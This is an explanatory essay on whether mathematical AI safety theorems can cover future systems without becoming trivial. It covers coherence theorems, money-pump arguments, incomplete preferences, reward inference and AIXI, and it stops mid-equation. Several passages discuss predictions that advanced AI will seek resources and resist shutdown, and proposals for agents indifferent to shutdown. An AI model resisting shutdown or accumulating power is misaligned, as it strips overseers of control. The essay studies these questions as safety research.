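# Can theoretical AI safety results cover unknown future systems without becoming trivial?

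## What makes a safety result general and what makes it trivial

AI safety theory uses mathematics to prove how AI systems will or will not behave. Most safety research is experimental. Researchers test an existing model, find faults and try to train them away. A theorist instead describes a class of systems, such as every agent that reliably achieves its goals, and proves something that must hold for all of them, including those nobody has built yet. Theorists have tried this approach on questions such as whether capable agents will seek power, whether they must have an internal model of their surroundings, and whether any test could certify them as safe.

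A theorem about all possible AI systems can use only what they all have in common, whereas one about a particular chess program can use everything its programmers know about it. The properties shared by all AI systems may be so few that the general theorem, though true, gives an engineer or a regulator nothing to act on.

### Why anyone wants theorems about systems that do not exist

The usual reason for seeking a proof is that a test shows only how a system behaved in the situations its testers thought of. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research funder ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) worried that a powerful AI might anticipate and exploit states of the world beyond human experience, which would make empirical testing "insufficiently reliable for certification". A proof covers every case that satisfies its premises, including cases nobody imagined beforehand.

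Researchers who want theorems also hope that a safety argument will still hold when the system becomes more capable, when it works in settings unlike its training, and when it helps to build its successors, so that nobody has to start again with each new model. If the first serious failure might be impossible to recover from, people will want far more confidence than a good test score gives them.

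The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, exists to pursue this programme. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. RESI holds that researchers can study systems that do not exist yet by studying the "principles and constraints that any system has to satisfy". It places this work among what Herbert Simon called the sciences of the artificial, which study what people could design as well as how existing things behave.

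The institute takes cryptography as its model. People once made ciphers ad hoc, others broke them, and the makers patched them. Modern cryptography began when researchers wrote exact definitions of security and invented schemes that satisfy them under explicit mathematical assumptions. The comparison is good because a typical security proof already covers unknown future systems. It shows that anyone who could break the scheme with a feasible amount of computing could use the same method to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible, such as factoring certain huge numbers. The proof doesn't depend on who the attacker is or how the attacker's software works, so it covers an enormous class of attackers while still ruling out a great deal.

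RESI adds that these inventions "have withstood decades of attack", but events in December 2026 weakened that claim somewhat. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption*, report a US government statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. Anthropic and OpenAI then announced that each had found weaknesses. Such discoveries need not refute any theorem. Security proofs assume that some problem is hard, so if someone finds an easy solution, the theorem remains true but no longer shows that the scheme is secure. AI safety also differs from cryptography in what is unknown. Cryptographers design their own schemes, and only the attacker is unknown, whereas in AI safety the unknown is the system that people hope to trust. "Harm" is also much harder to define than "secrecy".

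Mathematicians from outside cryptography are also starting to work on AI safety. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) describes the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which has an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full research semester starts in January 2027. Its scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", he says in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, and he thinks mathematicians are unusually comfortable building things when they do not yet know the answers. *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) calls mathematics critical to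 understanding the theoretical foundation of a technology. That is a reason to try, but it leaves open whether there will be anything for the theorems to apply to.

### The common form of a result

Four terms come up often. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action for every history of observations and actions so far. It fully specifies the agent's behaviour, but not the internal workings that produce it. The *environment* is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and rewards, such as a video game or a power grid. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes. Theorists often describe an agent as maximising the function's expected value, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best policy available. If the best policy for a delivery robot would deliver 100 parcels a day and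 the robot delivers 92, its regret is 8 parcels.

With these in hand, most safety theorems take one form:

Every system in class S that meets premise A has property C.

The class S is the *scope* of the result. The *premise* A is a condition a system must meet for the result to apply. The *content* is what the result rules out, namely a system in S that meets A but lacks C. For example, every program that stops within one second has written no more data to memory than the machine can write in one second. This result covers programs that nobody has written yet, anyone with a clock can check its premise, and it rules out something specific.

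We can move a condition between the class S and the premise A without changing the theorem. For example, the class could be "every program that stops within a second", with no premise at all. The choice matters in practice because titles and abstracts emphasize the class, while anyone applying the result to an actual system has to check the premise. A result about "all agents" with a demanding premise may apply to fewer real systems than a modest result about one type of neural network.

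### Why a wider class shares fewer properties

Suppose that a class S lies inside a larger class S′. Take any property C that every member of S′ has. Each member of S is also a member of S′, so each member of S has C. Every property common to the larger class is therefore common to the smaller one. Writing P(S) for the set of properties that all members of S share:

if S ⊆ S′, then P(S′) ⊆ P(S).

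Widening the class can leave the list of shared properties as it was or shorten it. It can never add to the list.

In the most general case, S′ contains every possible policy. For any history and any action available after it, some policy takes that action. A theorem that covers all policies without further conditions therefore cannot rule out any action in any situation. For example, if "shut down the hospital's power" is an available action, some policy does it, so the theorem cannot exclude it.

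A commenter in the online discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* observes that most problems in computability theory are intractable because programs are so complicated and diverse, and that progress comes from the areas with enough structure. On this view, the challenge for AI is to find a formal version of a problem that people can solve and that is still relevant to AI. Adam Shimi has described a similar trade-off for selection theorems, which concern the kinds of agent that a selection process favours.

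In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper measured a statement's empirical content by what it forbids. By that measure, applying the same property to a wider class adds content. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" forbids more than "all planets move in circles", since a comet on some other path would refute only the first. It also forbids more than "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses", because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. But a theorist has to pick a property that holds across the whole class, and fewer strong properties do as the class grows, so true statements about wider classes tend to be weaker.

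The way out is to let the property itself be a conditional, or a matter of degree. A toy case shows how this works. A lamp turns red or green with equal probability, and an agent earns a point by pressing the left button for red and the right button for green. Let p be the agent's chance of pressing correctly. It is the average of two chances, pressing right on green and pressing left on red, and the chance of pressing left on red is one minus the chance of pressing right on red. So

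p = ½ × [P(right | green) + 1 − P(right | red)],

which rearranges to

P(right | green) − P(right | red) = 2p − 1.

The left-hand side measures how strongly the agent's presses depend on the lamp. The best policy is right every time, so the agent's regret per round is r = 1 − p, and the dependence equals 1 − 2r. An agent with regret 0.05 must have a dependence of 0.9. An agent that always presses the same button has regret 0.5 and dependence zero.

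That equation holds for every agent, including a neural network, a pigeon or a machine built in 2100. It is not trivial, because it rules out an agent that does well at the task while ignoring the lamp. It is also consistent with the derivation above, because the link between regret and dependence is a property that all agents share. The link is still informative, since a more competent system's behaviour must track the world more closely. But the theorem doesn't constrain how the agent behaves outside the room with the lamp.

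### Four ways to be trivial

A theorem can be correct and still useless. There are four main ways for this to happen, each with a caricature to match:

1. The result rules nothing out. "Every AI system will either resist being switched off or not resist it."
2. No system ever meets the premises, or the premises already contain the conclusion. "An agent that foresees every consequence and wants only what is good will do no harm."
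3. The numerical bound is vacuous, that is, too loose to inform anyone. "This system will fail on at most 100 per cent of inputs."
4. The result shows that something exists and gives no way to find it. "Some setting of this network's trillion weights makes it both useful and harmless."

Real cases are seldom this clear-cut, and some results that seem trivial later turn out to be useful. A premise that no present system meets may become a design target, and later work may tighten a loose bound. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that codes exist which carry messages almost without error at rates up to a channel's capacity, but his proof did not provide a practical code. Engineers spent decades looking for one, partly because they knew that reliable codes existed.

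In a strict sense, the premises of every valid proof contain its conclusion, so this alone does not make a safety result trivial. The complaint has force when establishing the premises is as hard as establishing the conclusion directly. A conditional safety argument ("if X, then this system is safe") is useful when people can be much more confident of X than they were of the system's safety. X need not be proved. Some alignment researchers would be happy to switch on an AI whose safety followed from Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, even without a proof of the conjecture.

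We can ask four questions of any safety theorem: which systems it covers, what it assumes and whether anyone can check that assumption for a system that does not exist yet, what behaviour it rules out, and what anyone would do differently because of it. The lamp theorem does fairly well on these questions. It covers every agent. Its premise is the agent's score, which testers can count only once the agent exists. It rules out success without attention to the lamp, so a designer who wants an agent blind to the lamp must accept poor performance.

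The question about assumptions is the easiest to skip. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks whether researchers move "a bit too easily" between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. A theorem about an idealised agent might apply to a future system but not a present chatbot, or the other way round, or to neither, so researchers have to check its assumptions against each system separately.

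### Earlier accounts of the trade-off

Biologists had this argument sixty years ago. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) noted that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if the equations could be solved, nobody would understand the solution. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins held that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once. He described three strategies. Fishery biologists gave up generality and got testable numbers for particular situations. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, writing general and exact equations in the hope that the errors would cancel. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or which way it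 bends, and his predictions were inequalities.

A result of the form "the more competent the system, the more of C" follows Levins's own strategy. It stays general by predicting a direction or a minimum instead of an exact behaviour.

He also had a test for whether a result depends on the simplifications behind it, which was to treat the same problem with several models that simplify in different ways. If they all gave the same result, he called it a robust theorem, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, three different models showed that species in an uncertain environment evolve towards broader niches. A claim that failed the test was that fast-breeding populations end up smaller on average. It follows from the standard equation for population growth, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r its rate of increase and K the number that the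 habitat can carry. But if a single term, −px, is added for losses to outside predators, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which *rises* with r, reversing the claim. Safety theorems that rest on a single idealised model of an agent may likewise depend on that model's simplifications.

Philosophers have since argued about how deep the trade-off goes. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that in some cases the three properties cannot vary independently. Levins replied that they had turned a discussion of model building into a discussion of models, that he never meant his three strategies as a complete list, and that the notion of trade-offs was what mattered. John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg later distinguished three kinds of trade-off, from a strict one, in which any gain in one property forces a loss in the other,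 to weaker limits on maximizing both. They also distinguished generality over the actual things a model fits from generality over the possible things it could fit, and found trade-offs with precision in several of the pairings, but not all.

The distinction between actual and possible systems matters for AI because people can show today that a theorem about future systems is general over possible systems, but they can find out whether it covers any actual ones only when someone builds them.

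A recent attempt to turn the trade-off into a law for AI went badly, in an instructive way. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposed that no AI system can combine provable correctness with a rich, open-ended domain. He defined the certainty C(M) of a system M as one minus its error probability on the worst possible input. For its scope S(M) he took K(I) + K(O), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given object, and I and O are the sets of possible inputs and outputs. (Scope here describes one system's domain, whereas the scope of a theorem is a class of systems.) The conjecture is that for some universal constant k between 0 and 1, every "sufficiently expressive" system satisfies

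C(M) × S(M) ≤ k.

If so, any system with a scope above k must sometimes err, however much training or engineering goes into it. Floridi contrasts a calculator that handles only single digits and never errs with GPT-4, which handles a broad range of tasks but makes mistakes. Based on the conjecture, he recommends putting a small verified core, such as a car's braking controller, inside a larger system that tolerates some errors, and he advises against regulations that require perfect correctness on open roads. He leaves open whether the formula is a theorem or only an empirical regularity, though he leans towards the latter, and he invites refutations.

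*No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) shows that the conjecture fails under both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the version where no valid program may be the beginning of another, every program is at least one bit long, so S(M) is at least 2. A perfect system would need S(M) to be at most k, which is less than 1. Under the formula, then, no system could be right even half the time on its worst input, and Floridi's flawless calculator is a counterexample. For the other version, Immediato picks an output set whose shortest description is very long, writes down any specification of correct answers, and defines a mechanism that equals the specification. The mechanism's certainty is 1, and its scope can be made arbitrarily large.

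This fairly refutes Floridi's formula as a universal claim, but it leaves his intuition about as plausible as it was before. It shows that such a mechanism exists without helping anyone build one, because the mechanism is correct by definition, and the practical worry was always how to get a broad system that matches its specification and how to know that it does.

The definitions also had problems. Floridi never specified what "sufficiently expressive" means, so a defender could try to save the conjecture by narrowing the phrase, though Immediato notes that excluding simple finite mechanisms would also exclude the cases that motivated it. Immediato had pointed out in an earlier critique, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), that no general algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so an engineer could not use the inequality even if it were true. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of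 breadth. The set of all strings of up to a thousand characters is enormous but has low complexity, because a very short program can print it, while a list of fifty random thousand-character strings has high complexity.

### Starting from minimal premises, or buying more attempts

One proposal among alignment researchers for working within this trade-off is to begin with premises so weak that they plainly hold in our universe, and see what follows. The first conclusions will be limited. The theorist then checks them against experiments, adds conditions to get stronger conclusions, and drops any condition the proof doesn't need. Supporters point to the theory of computation, whose idealised machines describe real computers well enough that its results apply to them with minor adjustments. If reality violates the premises, they say, the theorist chose the wrong premises, which is no argument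 against theorems in general.

Critics think this underrates how much real training can differ from the theory. Suppose a team proves its training process safe using equations that treat training as a smooth flow. Actual training moves in finite steps. At a ridge in the loss landscape, the steps may go down one side while the smooth path goes down the other, and the team ends up with a different system from the one in its proof. A contractor might also run the training stages in the wrong order. In both cases the mathematics is sound, but the outcome depends on something the proof left out.

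It seems that a theorem with slightly false premises can still be evidence. Depending on the details, a proof that some software accepts correction in a world of Newtonian physics would tell people something about the same software in our quantum world. But the theorem no longer guarantees anything, and someone has to judge how much of the conclusion still holds when the premises are slightly wrong. Levins's population equation shows that a small error in the premises can invalidate the conclusion entirely.

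The critics' more radical objection is that developers who believe they have only one chance to get a powerful system right should work on getting more chances. They should deploy gradually, learn from failures that people can survive, and correct their mistakes. There is some historical support for putting practice before theory, since people gambled for millennia without probability theory and central banks existed long before macroeconomics. But theory can also come first, as Turing's theory of computation came before computers.

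Defenders of theorems concede that formal arguments matter less if AI improves gradually and each generation of systems yields lessons in time for the next. They want theorems for cases where capabilities jump and the lessons come too late. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how abrupt progress will be, which mathematics cannot settle. Defenders and critics of theorems are also less opposed than they sound, because a theorem with a checkable premise gives experimenters something specific to test.

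Proving theorems now takes much less work than it did when this debate began. *Math for alignment; ProgramBench; and Mirendil shows what RSI means* (Clark, 2026) describes how the safety startup Resolution, which expects theory to fall short of full guarantees, had AI agents write a computer-checked proof of the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem in geometry that bears on how neural networks generalise. A researcher and a team of agents first drew up a plan, whose detailed version ran to 112 pages. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in computing, and produced about 600,000 lines of formal proof. Critics of the theorem programme used to say that formulating the right theorem would be harder than proving it. When agents can do the proving, most of the theorist's remaining work is choosing the theorem's scope, premises and content.

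## Coherence theorems and the claim that agents maximise utility

Since about 2007, AI safety researchers have argued that any sufficiently advanced AI will behave as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function. The claim is supposed to hold for every architecture and training method because it rests on theorems about preferences.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over a set of outcomes, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain and a 70 per cent chance of sun. Suppose that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

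1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, then it also prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
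4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and it prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

Then there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome ω, such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where L(ω) is the probability of ω under L. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the axioms has no such function.

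The theorem lets us predict all of an agent's choices among lotteries from one number per outcome, even though a handful of outcomes allows infinitely many lotteries. But it doesn't restrict what those numbers are, so an agent can satisfy all four axioms however it ranks the outcomes.

### Money pumps, and why the theorem seemed to cover future AI

We still need a reason to think that an AI nobody has built yet would satisfy the axioms. The usual reason given is that others can exploit an agent that doesn't. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates this with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). She would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) because it pays a lot more. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers A to B for the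 same reason. A corrupt dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, $20 to swap C for B, and $20 to swap B for A. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

An academic who knew the dean's plan could take C and then stop, so Gustafsson reorders the offers. Applied to this example, his version would have the dean announce that she can pay $20 now to keep A and end the meeting. If she declines, he will offer her B, and if she declines that, C. She could keep A for free by refusing everything, but she knows she would take C at the end. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay then means getting B, and she prefers A to B even at a cost of $20. So she pays to keep a contract she already holds, despite knowing the dean's plan.

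Gustafsson also offers money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. His conclusion is about what rationality requires, but AI researchers wanted a prediction, so they added a claim about selection. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two versions. Agents that pay to trade in circles end up poorer, so competition may eliminate them. And reinforcement learning, the dominant method for training agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward, so an objective is there from the start. Others added that people could never catch a much cleverer system in an exploitable inconsistency, because the system would have noticed it first. If all this is right, we can model any advanced AI as a utility maximiser without knowing anything else about it. Many writers went on to predict that such systems would acquire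 resources and resist shutdown.

### Every behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the description excludes nothing if utility may depend on an agent's whole history. His argument takes four steps:

1. Pick any policy at all.
2. Define a utility function that awards one point whenever the agent does what this policy would do after the history so far, and no points otherwise.
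3. Over a run of T steps, the policy earns T points, which is the maximum. An agent that acts differently along the way earns fewer. So the policy maximises this utility function.
4. Since we could have picked any policy, every policy maximises some utility function.

(If an agent can affect how long the run lasts, it might gain by departing from the policy once in order to play for longer. Awarding no points after the first departure fixes that.)

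A robot whose motors run off a random number generator maximises the utility function that awards points for exactly the twitches it makes. Nobody can exploit it, and it has no tendency to take over anything. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, so it doesn't imply goal-directedness. The worries about advanced AI concern systems that consistently steer towards particular outcomes. Shah thought people might well build such systems, but the reason to expect them has to come from outside the coherence theorems.

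A small example shows where the content went. An agent chooses once between A and B, once between B and C, and once between C and A. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns:

| A or B | B or C | C or A | Ranking that explains the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A > B > C |
| A | C | A | A > C > B |
| B | B | A | B > A > C |
| B | B | C | B > C > A |
| A | C | C | C > A > B |
| B | C | C | C > B > A |
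| A | B | C | none (cycle) |
| B | C | A | none (cycle) |

If utility depends only on the item obtained, and each choice shows a strict preference, the two cyclic patterns are impossible. The first would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). The preferences must be strict because an agent that is indifferent among all three items could produce any of the eight patterns. The dean has to collect money to rule this out, since someone who pays $20 to swap is not indifferent.

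If utility can also depend on the menu, "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" become different outcomes. There are then six outcomes, and each appears in only one of the three choices, so we can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picked and 0 to whatever it rejected. All eight patterns then maximise utility, and the theory excludes none of them. Letting utility depend on the history has the same effect, since "A, chosen first" then differs from "A, chosen third".

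The loss looks small with three items, but it grows quickly as items are added. Ten items make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns of choice, of which only 3.6 million fit a ranking of the items. A utility function over items therefore excludes all but about one pattern in ten million, while a utility function over items and menus still excludes none. The same theorem applies in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from what the person applying it counts as an outcome.

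### Whether agents must have complete preferences

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found a gap earlier in the argument. AI safety writers had often claimed that certain theorems show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley found that none of the theorems they cited establishes this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives start from axioms and aren't about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that people with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

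The axiom in doubt is completeness. Thornley imagines choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. You may have no preference between them, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If you were indifferent, the extra dollar would make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have what philosophers call a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

There is a money pump for such cases too. You swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar, and you don't disprefer what you get to what you give up in either swap. You have lost a dollar, but unlike the academic with cyclic preferences, you were never compelled to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a rule of never choosing anything that you strictly disprefer to an option you turned down earlier. Under this rule, you refuse the egg minus a dollar once you have given up the egg. He proves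 that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose that an agent has a price, positive or negative, for switching between any two possible worlds, and that no cycle of switches extracts money from it. Then, if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2 and from world 2 to world 3, it would have to receive money to move from world 3 to world 1. The theorem is about exploitation and has a two-line proof. Thornley accepted it but noted that ruling out cycles is a much weaker condition than utility maximisation. Shah acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every pair of worlds assumes completeness. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether the field had made a serious mistake.

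Gustafsson's book contains a stronger reply. He holds that only the options still open should guide a choice, so the egg you gave up is a sunk cost and Thornley's rule is irrational. He then builds a money pump that works on cautious agents who accept this. You hold the egg, and you can pay one dollar to keep it and stop. If you decline, you can pay two dollars to keep it and stop. If you decline again, you can take the album. If you decline that too, you choose between the egg for free and the album minus a dollar. You might pick the album minus a dollar at that last step, so you cautiously take the album one step earlier. At the two-dollar offer, you might either pay or decline. Declining the first offer therefore risks a two-dollar payment and offers no prospect you prefer to paying one dollar, so you pay the dollar.

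An agent following Thornley's rule also escapes this pump, because it declines the first offer and the rule then forbids it to pay two dollars. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent may let refused offers influence its later choices. Philosophers can argue about whether that is rational, but for a prediction about AI we only need to know whether a system might do it. Since the rule prevents losses and never makes the agent give up anything it prefers, it is hard to see why training would remove it.

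*Why Not Subagents?* takes the other side. John Wentworth, who co-wrote it, had once described an agent that never swaps anchovy pizza for mushroom or the reverse, and had seen nothing wrong with it. He changed his mind because a system with incomplete preferences can commit itself in advance to more complete ones and do better by its original standards. Critics answered that this holds for an agent that judges each trade separately and vetoes any that is worse by one of its internal rankings, but that an agent that plans over the whole sequence of trades can avoid the loss without changing its preferences. Still, a designer who can build an agent with incomplete preferences and a special rule for handling them can probably build one with complete preferences more easily, so agents with complete preferences may turn out to be more common.

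Training data may also make a model's preferences complete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that people who supply preference data for aligning AI generally have to pick one of two alternatives and cannot say that the two are incomparable. Forcing the choice can make a rational person look irrational. If models trained on such data end up with complete preferences, the form of the question is a more likely cause than any money pump.

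Some theorems suggest that an agent with complete preferences will almost always either resist shutdown or seek it, because the slightest change upsets exact indifference. Some researchers therefore hope to train agents that have a preferential gap between shutting down early and running for longer. That plan would fail if every capable agent had to complete its preferences, but it remains possible under Thornley's argument.

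### Attempts to restore the content

The academic in the dean's office could claim that she prefers B to "A, after paying for something I could have had for free", and then her choices show no cycle. Gustafsson saw that if people could redescribe outcomes like this without limit, his requirements would be compatible with any sequence of choices. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. For example, staying at home may be cowardly when the alternative is a mountain climb but not when it is a city tour. Since a person may reasonably care about cowardice, Gustafsson would let her treat these as different outcomes, but not merely because the alternatives were different.

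His principle gives the theory content again, but it requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about. Even if we are willing to make that judgement for human beings, nothing guarantees that a machine's preferences will conform to it.

Another proposal is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how it came about. This blocks Shah's construction in simple models, but it is too narrow, since most people care whether someone earned their money or stole it. It also fails if the state includes a record of the past, such as a memory chip that logs the agent's actions, because a utility function over states can then reward any history.

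A better reply from defenders of the original argument is that Shah's strange utility functions would not survive training. If developers grade a system on what it achieves, they will penalise strategies that run in circles, even though these maximise some utility function over histories. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise calls Shah's argument technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence pushes agents towards goal-directedness even if it doesn't logically require it.

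They are probably right about many systems. But then the theorem contributes little, and the conclusion depends mostly on the empirical premise that training on outcomes produces agents that care about outcomes. Levine warns that agents trained to maximise a reward often don't adopt that reward as their goal, especially in settings that differ from training. Researchers can test the premise for a particular training method, but not for methods that haven't been invented yet.

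A final option is to limit the utility function's complexity. For an arbitrary policy, Shah's function is a table with an entry for every history. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most n bits, so utility functions that short can single out only a tiny fraction of the mathematically possible policies. But the excluded policies are mostly ones that no computer could run. Any AI that someone builds runs on a program, and a utility function that gives one point for doing what that program would do is only slightly longer than the program.

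A tighter limit would require the utility function to be much shorter than the program. "Win at chess" takes a few lines to define, whereas a neural network that plays well may have millions of weights. We could use a goal that compact to predict something about the network's moves in positions nobody has seen. But this is an assumption that only some systems satisfy, so someone has to show that a given system satisfies it.

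### Why behaviour does not identify goals

Even a short utility function that fits an agent's behaviour perfectly may not describe what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem for humans in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Engineers would like an AI to learn people's preferences by watching them, but people make systematic mistakes, so the AI must infer both their preferences and their errors.

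Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R represents what the agent wants. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) fits the evidence if p(R) = π. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that it knows π and the environment perfectly.

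Any reward function R is compatible with a person's observed policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann call this one-line proof trivial, but it has an unpleasant consequence for an assistant that tries to infer its user's reward function from behaviour. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst regret possible. Observation can't rule out that reward function, so the assistant can't be sure it isn't serving its user that badly.

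Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so a shorter program means a simpler explanation, and show that three absurd explanations come out among the simplest. Applied to a woman who orders tea every morning, they are:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
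- She wants to do exactly what she does, at every moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and fails perfectly.

The woman who always succeeds has the reward function from Shah's construction, which gives one point for each action that matches the policy π. All three explanations are easy to write down given π, so they are barely more complex than π. No explanation that fits can be much simpler than π, because anyone who has p and R can compute π.

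A sensible explanation would be that she likes tea but is prone to certain biases, which it has to describe in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning has to get the size of every such effect right. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they leave this as a conjecture.

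Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. If the true planner and reward function are both reversed, the agent wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, so its behaviour is identical and the description is only a few bits longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their negation. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and playing well. The proof assumes a programming language in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. A contrived language could favour the right answer, but only if its designer already knew that answer.

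*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two theories of physics that make identical predictions, so that no data will ever favour one over the other. It doesn't matter which theory we use for prediction, but it matters a great deal which preferences we attribute to someone, because an AI that serves a person's values will act very differently from one that serves their negation.

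More observation can't solve the problem, so designers have to supply assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what other people want and what mistakes they make.

Anyone who tries to infer an AI's goals from its behaviour faces the same ambiguity. Someone who already knows the goal can sometimes recover the system's model of the world, but Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of model and goal. Developers have evidence that an observer of human behaviour lacks, because they chose the training rewards and can inspect the network's internals. That evidence may help them decide which assumptions about the planner are reasonable, but they still have to make some.

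## Agents judged across all computable environments

The theorems about preferences fit any behaviour because they leave the agent's goal open. Another line of theory fixes the goal and gets its generality from the range of environments it covers. At each step, the environment gives the agent a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent for every environment that a computer program could simulate, from noughts and crosses to a model of a planet.

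### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

Hutter's agent is called AIXI. It starts with a *prior*, a set of weights for how probable it considers each environment before it has seen anything. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so environments that predicted its observations badly lose weight. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, counting distant rewards less than near ones.

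The weights formalize Occam's razor. An environment ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Any prior that gives every computable environment some positive weight is called *universal*.

Shane Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). On their view, an agent is more intelligent the better it does across many different environments, and they scored a policy π by

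Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν).

The sum runs over all computable environments, and V(π, ν) is π's expected discounted reward in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only because it is defined to maximise this sum.

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that people could turn into a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this is hard, because a computer can only approach the true score in the limit. No computer can run AIXI either, but some computable policy comes as close to AIXI's score as we like, since a big enough lookup table could store AIXI's moves for as long as the discounted rewards still matter. This only shows that the table exists, though, and nobody knows how to fill it in.

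### Why the weights do the work

Suppose there are only two environments. Environment 1 pays 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and environment 2 does the opposite. An agent that goes left with probability p earns p in environment 1 and 1 − p in environment 2. If the environments have weights w and 1 − w, its score is

wp + (1 − w)(1 − p).

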